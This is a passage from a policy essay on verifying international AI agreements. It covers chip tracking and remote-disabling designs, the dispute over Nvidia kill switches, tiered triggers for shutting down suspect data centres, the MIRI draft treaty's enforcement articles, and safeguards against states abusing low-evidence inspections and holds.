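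The state whose chips depend on licences fears the opposite, that its rival has hidden an extra off switch in the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour an openly published design, with the parties justifying every choice to one another. If the rivals can't do this, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. They advise against letting one bloc design the guarantee processor for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism might let that bloc restrict the chips in unexpected ways.

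Inspectors would also check the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart or otherwise testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been compromised, random sampling at that rate would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 5,000 compromised devices, the chance would be over 99%. The method is much better at detecting large-scale tampering than small-scale tampering, which suits an agreement concerned with large training runs.

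### The kill-switch dispute

Governments and companies have so far argued mainly about tracking chips, but the possibility of disabling them has also come up. American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect smuggling by verifying where exported chips are. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on July 31, it cited the lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claims by American experts that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had such a feature, and Nvidia said its chips contained no back doors.

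Five days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that its chips did not have kill switches and should not. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to optional software that lets customers monitor their own machines.

Reber's argument about hackers is serious, and Petrie's concern about destroyed keys supports it. The argument is strongest against a single secret switch held by one company or government, and weaker against a published design with several key holders. But even with several key holders, a bug in the licence circuit could affect every chip of the same model.

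Nvidia has since become somewhat more open to tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software judges location partly from communication delays. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) nevertheless told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone.

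The Chip Security Act is now part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, whose final text should appear this month. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips be covered by a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give smugglers time to prepare.

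It is unclear whether the industry considers the tracking requirements feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

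The provision that Rehman quotes is about finding diverted chips, not disabling them. But tracking could easily be extended to disabling. Ansari describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a tracking requirement might later become a disabling requirement, even if the H20 had neither capability.

### How far each measure can be undone

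| Question | Supervised shutdown | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Can the verifier lift it? | Yes, though restarting may take days | Yes, while enough key holders can sign |
| Can the target regain its position? | Its chips and checkpoint, but perhaps not its lead | The same, unless the chips are permanently disabled |
| Can it recover or be paid for lost time? | Extra chips or money can cover much of it | The same, but harm to essential services may be permanent |
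| Do behaviour and trust return? | Perhaps, after a rare and well-explained shutdown | Less likely |

Some designs include a deliberately irreversible feature, such as a FlexHEG enclosure that could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses if it detected tampering. Petrie and colleagues make this feature optional and keep the tamper detector separate so that no one can blow the fuses remotely. A verifier therefore could not use them as a punishment, but a clumsy repair might set them off. An agreement that treats disabling as reversible would do better to exclude the fuses, or at least pay for chips destroyed by accident.

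Even a small risk of permanent failure raises the threshold. If the 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each, they are worth $3 billion. A 1% chance that a temporary disabling becomes permanent therefore adds $30 million to the $48 million expected cost of a ten-day stop. Increasing the shutdown's extra harm in the earlier example by the same proportion, from 5 units to about 8, raises the threshold from 33% to 45%. The whistleblower's report, at 69%, would still justify the measure. If engineers could reduce the risk of permanent failure to one in a thousand, the threshold would be only about one percentage point higher than for a supervised shutdown.

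The effect on trust is harder to quantify. After a supervised shutdown, the host government still controls its own chips and can decide whether to cooperate next time, whereas a remote shutdown shows its officials that their data centres can't run without a foreign signature. China discouraged purchases of the H20 over a remote off switch that nobody had shown to exist. A government that had 100,000 of its chips disabled remotely would have a much stronger reason to build chips that don't need a licence.

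## Designing triggers from first suspicion to punishment

A verifier that can stop chips still needs rules about when it may do so, who decides, and how the stop ends. One option is for states to set tiered triggers in advance, specifying which responses each level of evidence permits.

### Five premises

The argument for tiered triggers has five premises:

1. Evidence of a violation usually arrives in stages.
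2. Waiting for all of it can be very costly.
3. Some responses do little lasting harm if the suspicion turns out to be false.
4. Those responses limit the danger in the meantime.
5. Punishing a compliant state is costly and difficult to undo.

If these claims are true, an agreement should allow reversible responses on partial evidence and reserve punishment for violations that its deciding body has formally established.

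Evidence arrives in stages only if the forbidden activity lasts long enough. The suspected run at the site with 100,000 chips takes weeks, so a power alarm, a whistleblower and an inspection can each add evidence before it ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a much stricter limit in a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would take less than three hours. A limit that low has to rely on approval before a run starts, because a run that short leaves no time to gather evidence in stages.

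The risk of waiting can also grow over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause their AI development but keep adding computing power. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. By month 24, its added chips would cut that to 5.74 months. The other side would then have less time to respond, so deterring a secret advance would take more monitoring. In the paper's example, monitoring costs more than it is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9.

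The scenario is invented, but it shows how a procedure that is fast enough when states sign could be too slow two years later. By a rough interpolation between Gan's figures, a four-week inquiry that left the secret work running would bring the date forward to about month 15. Shutting down the suspect site during the inquiry would avoid that loss. Gan's window is still months long, but inspectors may need to act within days at an individual site because a run there may be about to finish.

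Some responses cause little lasting harm as long as the supplier stores held chips and the operator saves its work before a shutdown, although trust is harder to restore.

These responses limit the danger only if they affect the chips the violator is using, and this is the weakest part of the argument. A hold does little about chips that are already installed, and a shutdown does nothing about a second site that nobody has found. A reversible response can look like action while leaving the danger in place, so the verifier has to check its effect in each case.

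The harms of wrongful punishment are the least controversial. Scher and colleagues' list of punishments includes making a state give up its AI hardware. A state that expects to lose data centres because of a faulty meter has little reason to join the agreement.

Together, the premises support graduated responses, but they don't show that states should fix the triggers in advance, since a council could match its response to the evidence case by case. The argument for fixing them is that rivals will agree more easily on what an unexplained power reading permits if they decide before one occurs.

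### What researchers have proposed

Baker and colleagues offer the fullest list of responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could begin by asking for clarification. Baker and colleagues note that arms control scholars value standing expert commissions for this purpose, because they can deal with misunderstandings quickly. The verifier could then examine the suspicious site, organisation or staff more intensively, for example by checking a larger sample of the declared work. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount all the material at a facility. Such an inquiry is expensive, which gives the inspected party a reason to keep good records.

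If the doubt remains, the list continues with more intrusive inspection, a precautionary pause of the suspect's clusters, and partial penalties.

Baker and colleagues do not say how strong the evidence should be for each option, how long the option should last, or who should decide. They advise caution with monitoring devices that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

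Daley's escalating consequences end with suspending access to each other's markets. Customers who leave during the suspension may not return when it ends, so this step belongs near the punitive end of the scale, after a finding.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They report that states tend not to request challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, when the suspect's patron is a great power. They propose that an anomaly in computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. They leave open how sensitive the trigger should be.

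The problem they describe would take a different form between the United States and China, where the suspect is itself a great power, but the remedy still helps. A government that wants a trade deal next month may prefer not to mention an unusual reading of electricity use. If the request for an explanation is automatic, the government doesn't have to decide whether to send one.

### Violations small enough to deny

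A state could try to stay below every threshold by cheating in small steps. One month it might use 2,000 chips for undeclared work and blame a software fault, and the next it might lose some logs. No single incident would justify more than a question, but together they could add up to a forbidden training run.

Partial penalties are meant to make this strategy unprofitable. Suppose a state cheating in this way has an unexplained incident in 60% of months, and a compliant state has one in 20%. If each incident triggered 5% of the full sanctions, the cheating state would incur an average of 36% of them a year. The compliant state would also incur an average of 12% a year, even though its incidents were caused only by bad luck and faulty software.

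A compliant state fares better when the evidence is pooled. If the probability of cheating starts at the usual 2%, one incident raises it to only about 6%, which is too low even for a hold. Each further incident triples the odds of cheating, and each month without one halves them. After eight months with an incident and four without, the probability is 89%, which is high enough for sanctions. A compliant state has only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of having incidents in eight or more months of a year.

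But pooling would catch only 44% of cheats in the first year, and a cheat that could limit itself to seven incidents would stay at 58%. The calculation also fails if the incidents share a cause. Partial penalties therefore catch more cheats, but they would burden compliant states every year.

An agreement could avoid some of this trade-off by making it a breach to leave an anomaly unexplained. If an operator must explain every anomaly within five days and doesn't, nobody needs to estimate the probability that it broke the rule. The penalty could be small and useful, such as an extra inspection or a requirement to keep logs for longer. A cheating operator could still invent explanations, but it would need seven a year, all consistent with the meter readings.

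### What the MIRI draft permits before a finding

The MIRI draft is the most detailed treaty text available for testing these ideas. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until people know how to do so safely. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the treaty, and a technical body would run the monitoring. Five of the draft's articles allow responses to suspicion or to a violation.

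| Article | Trigger | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Worrying abilities or behaviour in a monitored training run | Technical body | Pause the run |
| VII | Checks that cannot give enough assurance | Technical body | Require the chips to be powered off |
| X | "Credible information" about dangerous activities | Council | Inspect the site within 24 hours |
| XI | A violation that the council has determined | Council | Add restrictions, take chips, call for sanctions or recommend force |
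| XII | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Any party | Sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware |

Under Article VII, if the technical body can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must turn them off, even if no one suspects a violation. Inspectors or approved devices must confirm that the chips stay off. This puts the burden of proof on the inspected party, but the shutdown is largely reversible.

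Under Article X, officials waiting for access to a suspected site may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. This matters because someone could carry out a finished model on a storage device. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year on each party's territory. In the earlier example of 50 compliant sites with monthly power checks, false alarms alone would use up that quota in about eight months, so the parties couldn't inspect after every alarm.

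Article XI gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure, allows ten days. The council may call for sanctions or make the party give up hardware only after it finds a violation. Up to this point the draft resembles a tiered design, in which doubt can trigger questions, inspections and power-offs, but punishment requires a finding.

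Article XII departs from this pattern by allowing any party with "credible evidence" to attack another's AI hardware, by cyber operation or military strike, before the council has found anything. Evidence of an imminent intention is enough, even if no work is under way. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would need credible evidence of a large enough run but not of its purpose.

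The article does require the response to be necessary and proportionate, with force as a last resort. Outside emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", other measures must come first, such as sanctions, asset restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's *Summary* describes sanctions as another action that credible evidence permits, so a party acting alone could apparently impose them without the finding that the council needs. The exception for urgent cases is also wide, because any training run that might soon finish is time-sensitive.

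The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews the attack only afterwards. The earlier *Article XII*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report to a conference of all the parties. The full draft omits this requirement, so fewer governments would be sure to hear the result of the review.

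Scher and colleagues included the use of force in the treaty because they believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and that states which understood this would attack to prevent it whether or not a treaty mentioned force. They argue that saying so openly makes the deterrent clearer and lets the treaty restrict how states use force. They chose short deadlines for disputes, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before attacking.

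The evidence needed for a strike should depend on how much the strike would add to milder responses. When the host government agrees to a supervised shutdown, the chips are already off, and bombing them adds little except permanent damage. The strike should then require much stronger evidence than the shutdown, even if a missed violation could mean human extinction. Without this comparison, the break-even rule would seem to justify a strike on very little evidence when the stakes are that high.

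A strike adds far more if the host refuses to shut the site down than if it agrees, so Article XII is easier to defend as a response to refusal than to suspicion. Its trigger could require both credible evidence and a refusal to accept a verified shutdown. This would preserve most of the deterrent while giving a wrongly suspected state a way to avoid attack.

### When the accused has a veto

The council in the MIRI draft needs consensus for every proactive decision. If the suspect data centre were in China, China could block both the challenge inspection and the determination that Article XI requires. It could probably also cancel an order to power off the site, because each council member may veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for a member whose own chips are in question. The United States could do the same if it were the suspect.

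Article XII is the only one of these powers that the accuser could still use alone. The accused can therefore block the responses that are easiest to undo, but not the irreversible ones. If the accuser attacked, it could presumably use its own council seat to block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

The threat of force could keep the vetoes from being used, because a state that might otherwise face an air strike has a strong reason to let the inspectors in. Scher and colleagues also designed the council to reflect that neither power can be left out of an agreement on AI. But a procedure that works only while each side believes the other would bomb it is a poor way to handle a 27% suspicion.

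On a council of two, excluding the accused from the vote would let the accuser decide alone. For temporary measures, a better solution is to reverse the default. A hold or inspection would go ahead and run until a fixed date unless both members agreed to stop it sooner. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, under which a challenge inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the convention's council votes against it.

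That solution is unsuitable for punishment because one state's accusation would be enough to convict the other. A finding needs votes from outsiders, which would be unusual for an agreement between two states. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, the parties inspected each other in 95% of bilateral inspection arrangements. They argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political, though they are discussing a treaty with many members.

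### Three simpler designs

The parties could avoid much of this complexity by requiring strong evidence, say 80% confidence, for every response. Such a rule is easy to explain and difficult to abuse. With 50 sites under watch, the two or three false alarms in each round of checks would lead to questions but would not delay chip deliveries or shut down data halls. Compliant states would also avoid the loss of trust that even a well-run hold can cause.

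A single high threshold does little harm if strong evidence arrives quickly. Suppose the power alarm, the whistleblower's report and the missing logs appear over 12 days. When the verifier acted, a training run that had 60 days left at the first sign would still be far from complete, but one that had ten days left would already have finished. The threshold therefore suits an agreement with mature monitoring and very long training runs better than one that states might sign in the next few years.

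At the other extreme, chips could stay off unless their owner showed that their use was lawful. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and makes a good technical case for this approach. If every chip is in a monitored facility, someone can cut the power from a single point, which works reliably even when every other check is inconclusive. The verifier doesn't have to recognise a forbidden run. Owners would also have a strong incentive to pay for better monitoring, because it would let them turn their chips back on.

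*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" before they proceed. Luca Righetti, by contrast, assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous. He suggests that researchers first identify the evidence that would persuade governments to pause development, then design tests to produce it. Negotiators could write triggers in the same way.

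Whether it is worth keeping chips off by default depends on how bad a missed violation would be. If nothing is known about a site except the 2% starting probability of a violation, a shutdown is worthwhile only if stopping a violator does at least 49 times as much good as stopping a compliant operator does harm. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction will think that condition is easily met, but someone mainly worried about a rival's six-month lead probably won't.

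The approach also doesn't cover hidden facilities, however cautiously it is applied. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that these will be the first to escape control as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A public effort by the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though intelligence agencies could do better. A rule that turns off every declared chip whose use is in doubt also gives owners a reason to leave some chips undeclared.

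Governments might instead prefer to write no triggers and decide each case politically. Daley's history of nuclear testing supports this approach, because politicians settled how much doubt was acceptable, whatever the instruments showed. A state that wants to cheat can also learn from a published schedule exactly how large a discrepancy it can get away with. And nobody writing a list in 2027 will anticipate all the evidence that turns up in 2030. Leaders with discretion can consider the context, including whether the accused state seems to be preparing for a conflict or merely has an incompetent data centre operator.

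But discretion can also delay a response, as with the 17-month wait to blacklist Megaspeed. The parties can keep much of the benefit of discretion by making only the first step automatic and letting triggers permit later responses without requiring them. That first step would be a request for an explanation and a short hold.

### A schedule for the suspect data centre

The following schedule applies these ideas to the site with 100,000 chips. A panel of seven makes the serious decisions. Each of the two states names two members, and they jointly choose three from other countries. The probabilities guided the choice of triggers, but the treaty would describe the evidence in words, so nobody has to argue over whether a suspicion is 49% or 51% likely to be correct.

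| Day | Trigger | Who decides | Permitted response | Expires | Evidence needed to renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power reading outside the agreed margin (27%) | Automatic | Request for an explanation, order to preserve logs, and hold on shipments to the site | Day 30 | A second, independent source (above 40%) |
| 5 | No adequate explanation | Head of the secretariat | Challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours | Day 15 | A specific question that inspectors have yet to answer |
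| 8 | Independent report from an employee (69%) | Panel, four votes | Supervised shutdown | Day 18 | Evidence that still favours a violation after the inspection (above 50%) |
| 12 | Logs missing for the relevant weeks (96%) | Head of the secretariat | Formal charge, with ten days to reply | Day 28 | None; the panel must decide by then |
| 18 | Suspicion still above 50% | Panel, four votes | Second period of shutdown | Day 28 | None |
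| 28 | Specific account of the run that fits all the evidence (above 80%) | Panel, five votes | Finding of noncompliance, then sanctions | After one year | Continued violation, or refusal to repair the breach |

The number of votes required rises with the harm a mistake would do. The accuser's two members need support from two of the three outsiders for a shutdown, and from all three for a finding. The accused state can't block either decision alone.

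The schedule must also work when the evidence weakens. If a test shows that the meter was faulty, the hold ends the same day. If the inspectors find nothing and there is no whistleblower, the probability falls to about 7%, and the hold ends then too. A clean inspection after the whistleblower's report would leave the probability at about 31%. That is too low for the shutdown, which stops at once, but high enough for the hold to continue until it lapses on day 30.

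A run that finishes before day 8 would escape this schedule. The head of the secretariat could therefore be allowed to order a 72-hour shutdown when the records suggest that a run is nearly complete. The order would lapse unless the panel confirmed it. At $2 per chip-hour, a mistaken shutdown would cost about $14 million. Similarly, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the draft's technical limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

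If the host government refused to turn off the power, the panel could record the refusal as a procedural breach the same day and extend the hold to the state's other large sites.

If the panel hasn't reached a finding by day 28, the shutdown ends, even if most members remain suspicious. This rule is uncomfortable when the probability of a violation is 75%, because a violator could restart its run. The panel could reduce that risk by leaving power meters and network sensors at the site for six months, which would cost the operator far less than idle chips. The unexplained incident would stay on record and count towards any later pattern of incidents.

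Restoration needs its own deadlines. The supplier would release the stored chips within a day of the hold ending, and the inspectors would remove their seals as soon as the panel lifted the shutdown. No one could impose a new measure on the same evidence. A compliant operator whose site was off from day 8 to day 28 would have lost computing worth $96 million, plus almost $10 million for the restart. A fund financed by both states could compensate the operator in money or, if it faces close competition, in extra computing power delivered within weeks.

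## How low thresholds can be abused and what limits abuse

The schedule for the suspect data centre works only if the people raising alarms want to know the truth, and a government may have other motives. It could use doubtful evidence to slow a rival's AI development, collect secrets, help its own companies, or prolong a temporary measure until it amounts to a punishment. It would not need to fabricate evidence, because monthly power checks at 50 compliant sites produce about 30 false alarms a year from faulty readings and ordinary accidents, and a low evidentiary threshold permits a response to each one.

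### Ten pauses in a year

Suppose an agreement allows a two-week shutdown whenever the probability of a violation is above 25%. A power alarm alone puts the probability at 27%, so it is enough to justify a shutdown. The leading developer in one country trains its model across five linked sites, and closing any of them stops the run. Monthly checks at the five sites would produce about three false alarms a year. If the rival government arranges weekly checks instead, it would get about 13 and could order shutdowns for the ten where stopping the run would do the most damage.

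Each pause satisfies the rule and ends on time, but the developer loses 20 weeks in total. If every restart takes two days, the loss rises to nearly 23 weeks, and a training run that needs 29 weeks of computing takes the whole year.

A higher threshold would remove most of these opportunities. If a shutdown also required an independent report from an employee, and one false alarm in 20 came with a false report, the 13 opportunities would fall to fewer than one a year.

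The abuse is hard to see in any single pause, but the full record of checks would help reveal it. An honest verifier counts clean readings as well as alarms. If a forbidden run would already have been under way the week before, one clean reading that week means the next alarm raises the probability of a run to only about 4%, not 27%. An accuser who reports only the alarms is therefore exaggerating the evidence.

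The accuser's success rate is also informative. If each suspicion had a 27% chance of being correct, ten in a row would all be wrong only about 4% of the time. Such a run would justify an inquiry into the accuser, but it wouldn't prove bad faith, because the 27% depends on a guess about how common cheating is.

### Searching for secrets

An inspection can do damage even if it ends on time and finds nothing. On the earlier figures, 73% of inspections that follow a power alarm take place at compliant sites. A government that mainly wants to see how a rival trains its models can wait for an alarm at the right site.

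The inspectors' questions are likely to reveal this motive. To explain a power reading, they need meter records, job logs and chip counts. They don't need to ask how the developer chose its training data to check for a violation if no answer would change the probability of one. The host could also mark each copy of a document slightly differently to trace a leak to its recipient.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state requesting a challenge inspection must provide the information behind its concern. Inspectors may establish only the facts relevant to that concern and must use the least intrusive method that works. The inspected state can shield sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the concern. The requesting state may send an observer only if the inspected state agrees, but the final report must record any refusal.

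Such limits may not reassure a government with valuable secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that when a case requires people to read the declared records, the host's own employees could read them first. The data could stay in the owner's country, and the parties could delete it within days if no discrepancy appeared. The parties would still need to keep a list of unexplained incidents to catch violations made in small steps.

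Prevention matters more here than for the other abuses because, even after an inspection expires, the inspectors still know any secrets they learned.

### Favouring domestic companies

A government could hold chips bound for a foreign firm that competes with its own companies, while accepting a weak explanation from a foreign firm that buys from those companies. A low threshold makes this easier because so many firms qualify for a hold that officials can choose which firms' chips to hold.

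The timing of chip holds may reveal the accuser's motive, for example if the holds cluster just before product launches. Where the held chips go may reveal it too. If 5,000 chips meant for the suspect go to the accuser's own companies, those companies profit whether or not the suspicion is correct. Keeping the chips in a supervised warehouse would remove that profit.

Unequal treatment of similar cases would be the best evidence of abuse. Suppose alarms of equal strength occur at 15 sites owned by competitors of the accuser's companies and at 15 owned by those companies' customers. If the accuser imposes holds on 12 of the competitors' sites and three of the customers' sites, chance alone would produce a bias at least that large against competitors about once in 700 cases.

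Governments already accuse each other of this kind of favouritism. In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies for distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the accusations unfounded and said many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry has an interest in the dispute, and China Daily is a state newspaper. But outsiders can't test the charge of a double standard unless the US government publishes its evidence and explains how it treats American companies that do the same.

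### Temporary measures that never end

A low threshold can also make it impossible for a compliant state to clear itself. Suppose a power alarm puts the probability of a violation at 27%, and an inspection would find a hidden run 60% of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability falls to 13%. If a hold requires only a 10% probability, the verifier can keep it in place despite the clean result.

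Several signs would suggest that a hold has become a punishment. The verifier may cite the same evidence at every renewal, or fail to schedule the inspection that could settle the question. It may also demand something unrelated to the suspicion, such as a trade concession, before lifting the hold.

An interruption to inspections can outlast its original reason, as happened under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The two countries paused inspections because of COVID-19, and Russia later refused to reschedule them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that the commission for resolving such disputes worked by consensus, and that Russia had not met for a session since October 2021. An end date for the pause might have made Russia's refusal an open breach sooner, though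 it could not have forced Russia to admit inspectors.

### Testing the safeguards

The table matches each safeguard to the abuses it mainly addresses.

| Safeguard | Abuse it addresses | How an accuser could get around it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several parties | Slowing a rival; searching for secrets | Bring defensible cases one at a time | Show the panel every measure from the past year |
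| Automatic expiry | Endless renewal | Let one measure lapse and start another | Treat a new measure within 90 days as a renewal |
| Rising evidence for renewal | Endless renewal | Present one source as several | Trace where each report came from |
| Yearly limit | Slowing a rival | Use the whole allowance just before a product launch | Add a limit for each quarter |
| Published reasons | Favouring domestic companies | Cite secret intelligence | Show the full evidence to the panel's outside members |
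| Compensation | Slowing a rival | Pay, if the delay is worth more | Compensate in computing power |
| Penalties for bad faith | All four | Keep the real motive off the record | Judge the pattern of accusations |

Automatic expiry would not prevent the ten pauses, since each one already ends after two weeks. A panel that sees one case at a time might approve them all. The 90-day rule works better because it would require a probability above 50% for any pause within 90 days of the last one. Power alarms alone could then justify at most four pauses a year, or eight weeks in total.

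A yearly limit of 30 days of shutdown per developer would reduce the loss further, but a violator could exploit it by disturbing its own meters in January, waiting out 30 days of shutdown, and starting a forbidden run in February, when nobody could stop it. A violator could use up the 20 challenge inspections a year in the MIRI draft in a similar way. The limit should therefore apply only to measures based on weak evidence, and stop applying once the probability of a violation passes, say, 80%.

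Compensation has a precedent in the law of the sea. On the high seas, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship that it reasonably suspects of piracy or slave trading. Its officers check the ship's papers first and search further only if they are still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded, and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation for any loss or damage without having to show that the boarding was unreasonable. By contrast, a state that seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy is liable only if it acted without adequate grounds.

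The boarding rule suits temporary measures under an AI agreement better than the seizure rule does. The developer subjected to ten pauses might be unable to show that any pause lacked adequate grounds, but it would still have lost 20 weeks. The condition about the ship's own conduct is also useful, because an operator that destroyed its logs should not be compensated for the suspicion that followed.

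Compensation for wrongly stopping a ship can be slow. In 1999, an international tribunal ordered Guinea to pay about $2.1 million for wrongly arresting the oil tanker *Saiga* 20 months earlier. That case concerned an unlawful pursuit and arrest, not a boarding on suspicion, but compensation that late would be little help to an AI developer in a close race.

Having to pay for pauses may also fail to deter a rich accuser. At $2 per chip-hour, closing a site with 100,000 chips for two weeks and restarting it costs about $77 million, so ten pauses cost $768 million. A government might gladly pay that to delay a rival by 20 weeks, especially if the money came from a fund that the rival had half financed. It would have less to gain if it had to replace all the lost computing power with chips from its own country, because that would slow its own companies too. It would probably have to ship the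 chips, since few developers would run their best model in a rival's data centre.

A verifier that must pay for wrongful shutdowns will also wait for stronger evidence before acting. In the earlier dispute over the cost of a wrongful shutdown, having to pay for all the harm the inspected party claimed would raise the verifier's threshold from a 33% probability of a violation to 67%. This protects compliant operators, but it can also deter justified shutdowns if operators exaggerate their losses.

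Penalties for bad faith need more care than compensation. At a probability of 27%, nearly three in four honest accusations are wrong, so an agreement can't punish accusers just for being wrong. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council reviews every challenge inspection for abuse. If it finds any, it must consider whether the accuser should pay some of the inspection's cost. The article names no other specific penalty, and this one would hardly deter a major power. An AI agreement could instead suspend for a year an abusive accuser's right to request new measures. A violator could take advantage of that gap unless automatic triggers and the secretariat's own powers continued.

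### Inspections nobody requests

Fear of abuse can also lead negotiators to design a procedure that nobody uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection is an example, even though its formal safeguards favour the accuser. The convention's 41-member council has 12 hours after receiving a request to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both are on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them don't.

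No one had tested this rule by July 2025. According to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. There had been plenty of suspicions, however. Over the previous decade, the OPCW had carried out other kinds of missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom in response to the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals.

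The political consequences of making a formal accusation are a better explanation for this than the blocking vote, because 31 votes are so hard to assemble in 12 hours. This explanation fits particularly well in the cases Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, where the suspect has a powerful patron. The accuser also risks failure. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it, and if the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can present the result as proof of innocence.

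Governments are willing to accuse each other in public. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and backed technical help for Ukrainian-led investigations. Russia accuses Ukraine of using toxic substances and has asked for experts to visit Russia to help investigate, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026). In both cases, the accusing side seeks help with its own investigation, which is easier to arrange than sending inspectors into the accused state.

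The convention doesn't let the organisation's staff start an investigation themselves, as OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) points out. This strengthens the case for making the first step automatic in an AI agreement.

When states avoid the mild procedure, they may turn to something much harsher. A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition launched air strikes on Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. Unlike the strikes, an inspection would not have punished the attack, but it might have helped establish what was at that site before the coalition destroyed it.

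Preparations can also fall behind when a procedure goes unused. The OPCW update reports that by the end of May 2025, 51 states had not designated points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no record of available radio frequencies. The organisation still trains for challenge inspections, including with live chemical agents in Slovakia that month, but has never carried out a real one.

Masterson (2021), writing for the Arms Control Association, urged states to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections". An AI agreement could set this precedent by requiring each side to carry out, say, four short-notice inspections a year at sites chosen at random. An inspection would then no longer imply an accusation, and staff would get regular practice. However, more sites that comply with the agreement would expose information to inspectors, so the list of permitted questions should be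 even narrower for these visits than for those based on suspicion.

### Who could switch the chips off?

Abuse is most worrying when the measure is a remote off switch. Ansari considers the main objection political, because whoever controls the switch has a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable. China's reaction to the H20 chip supports this prediction.

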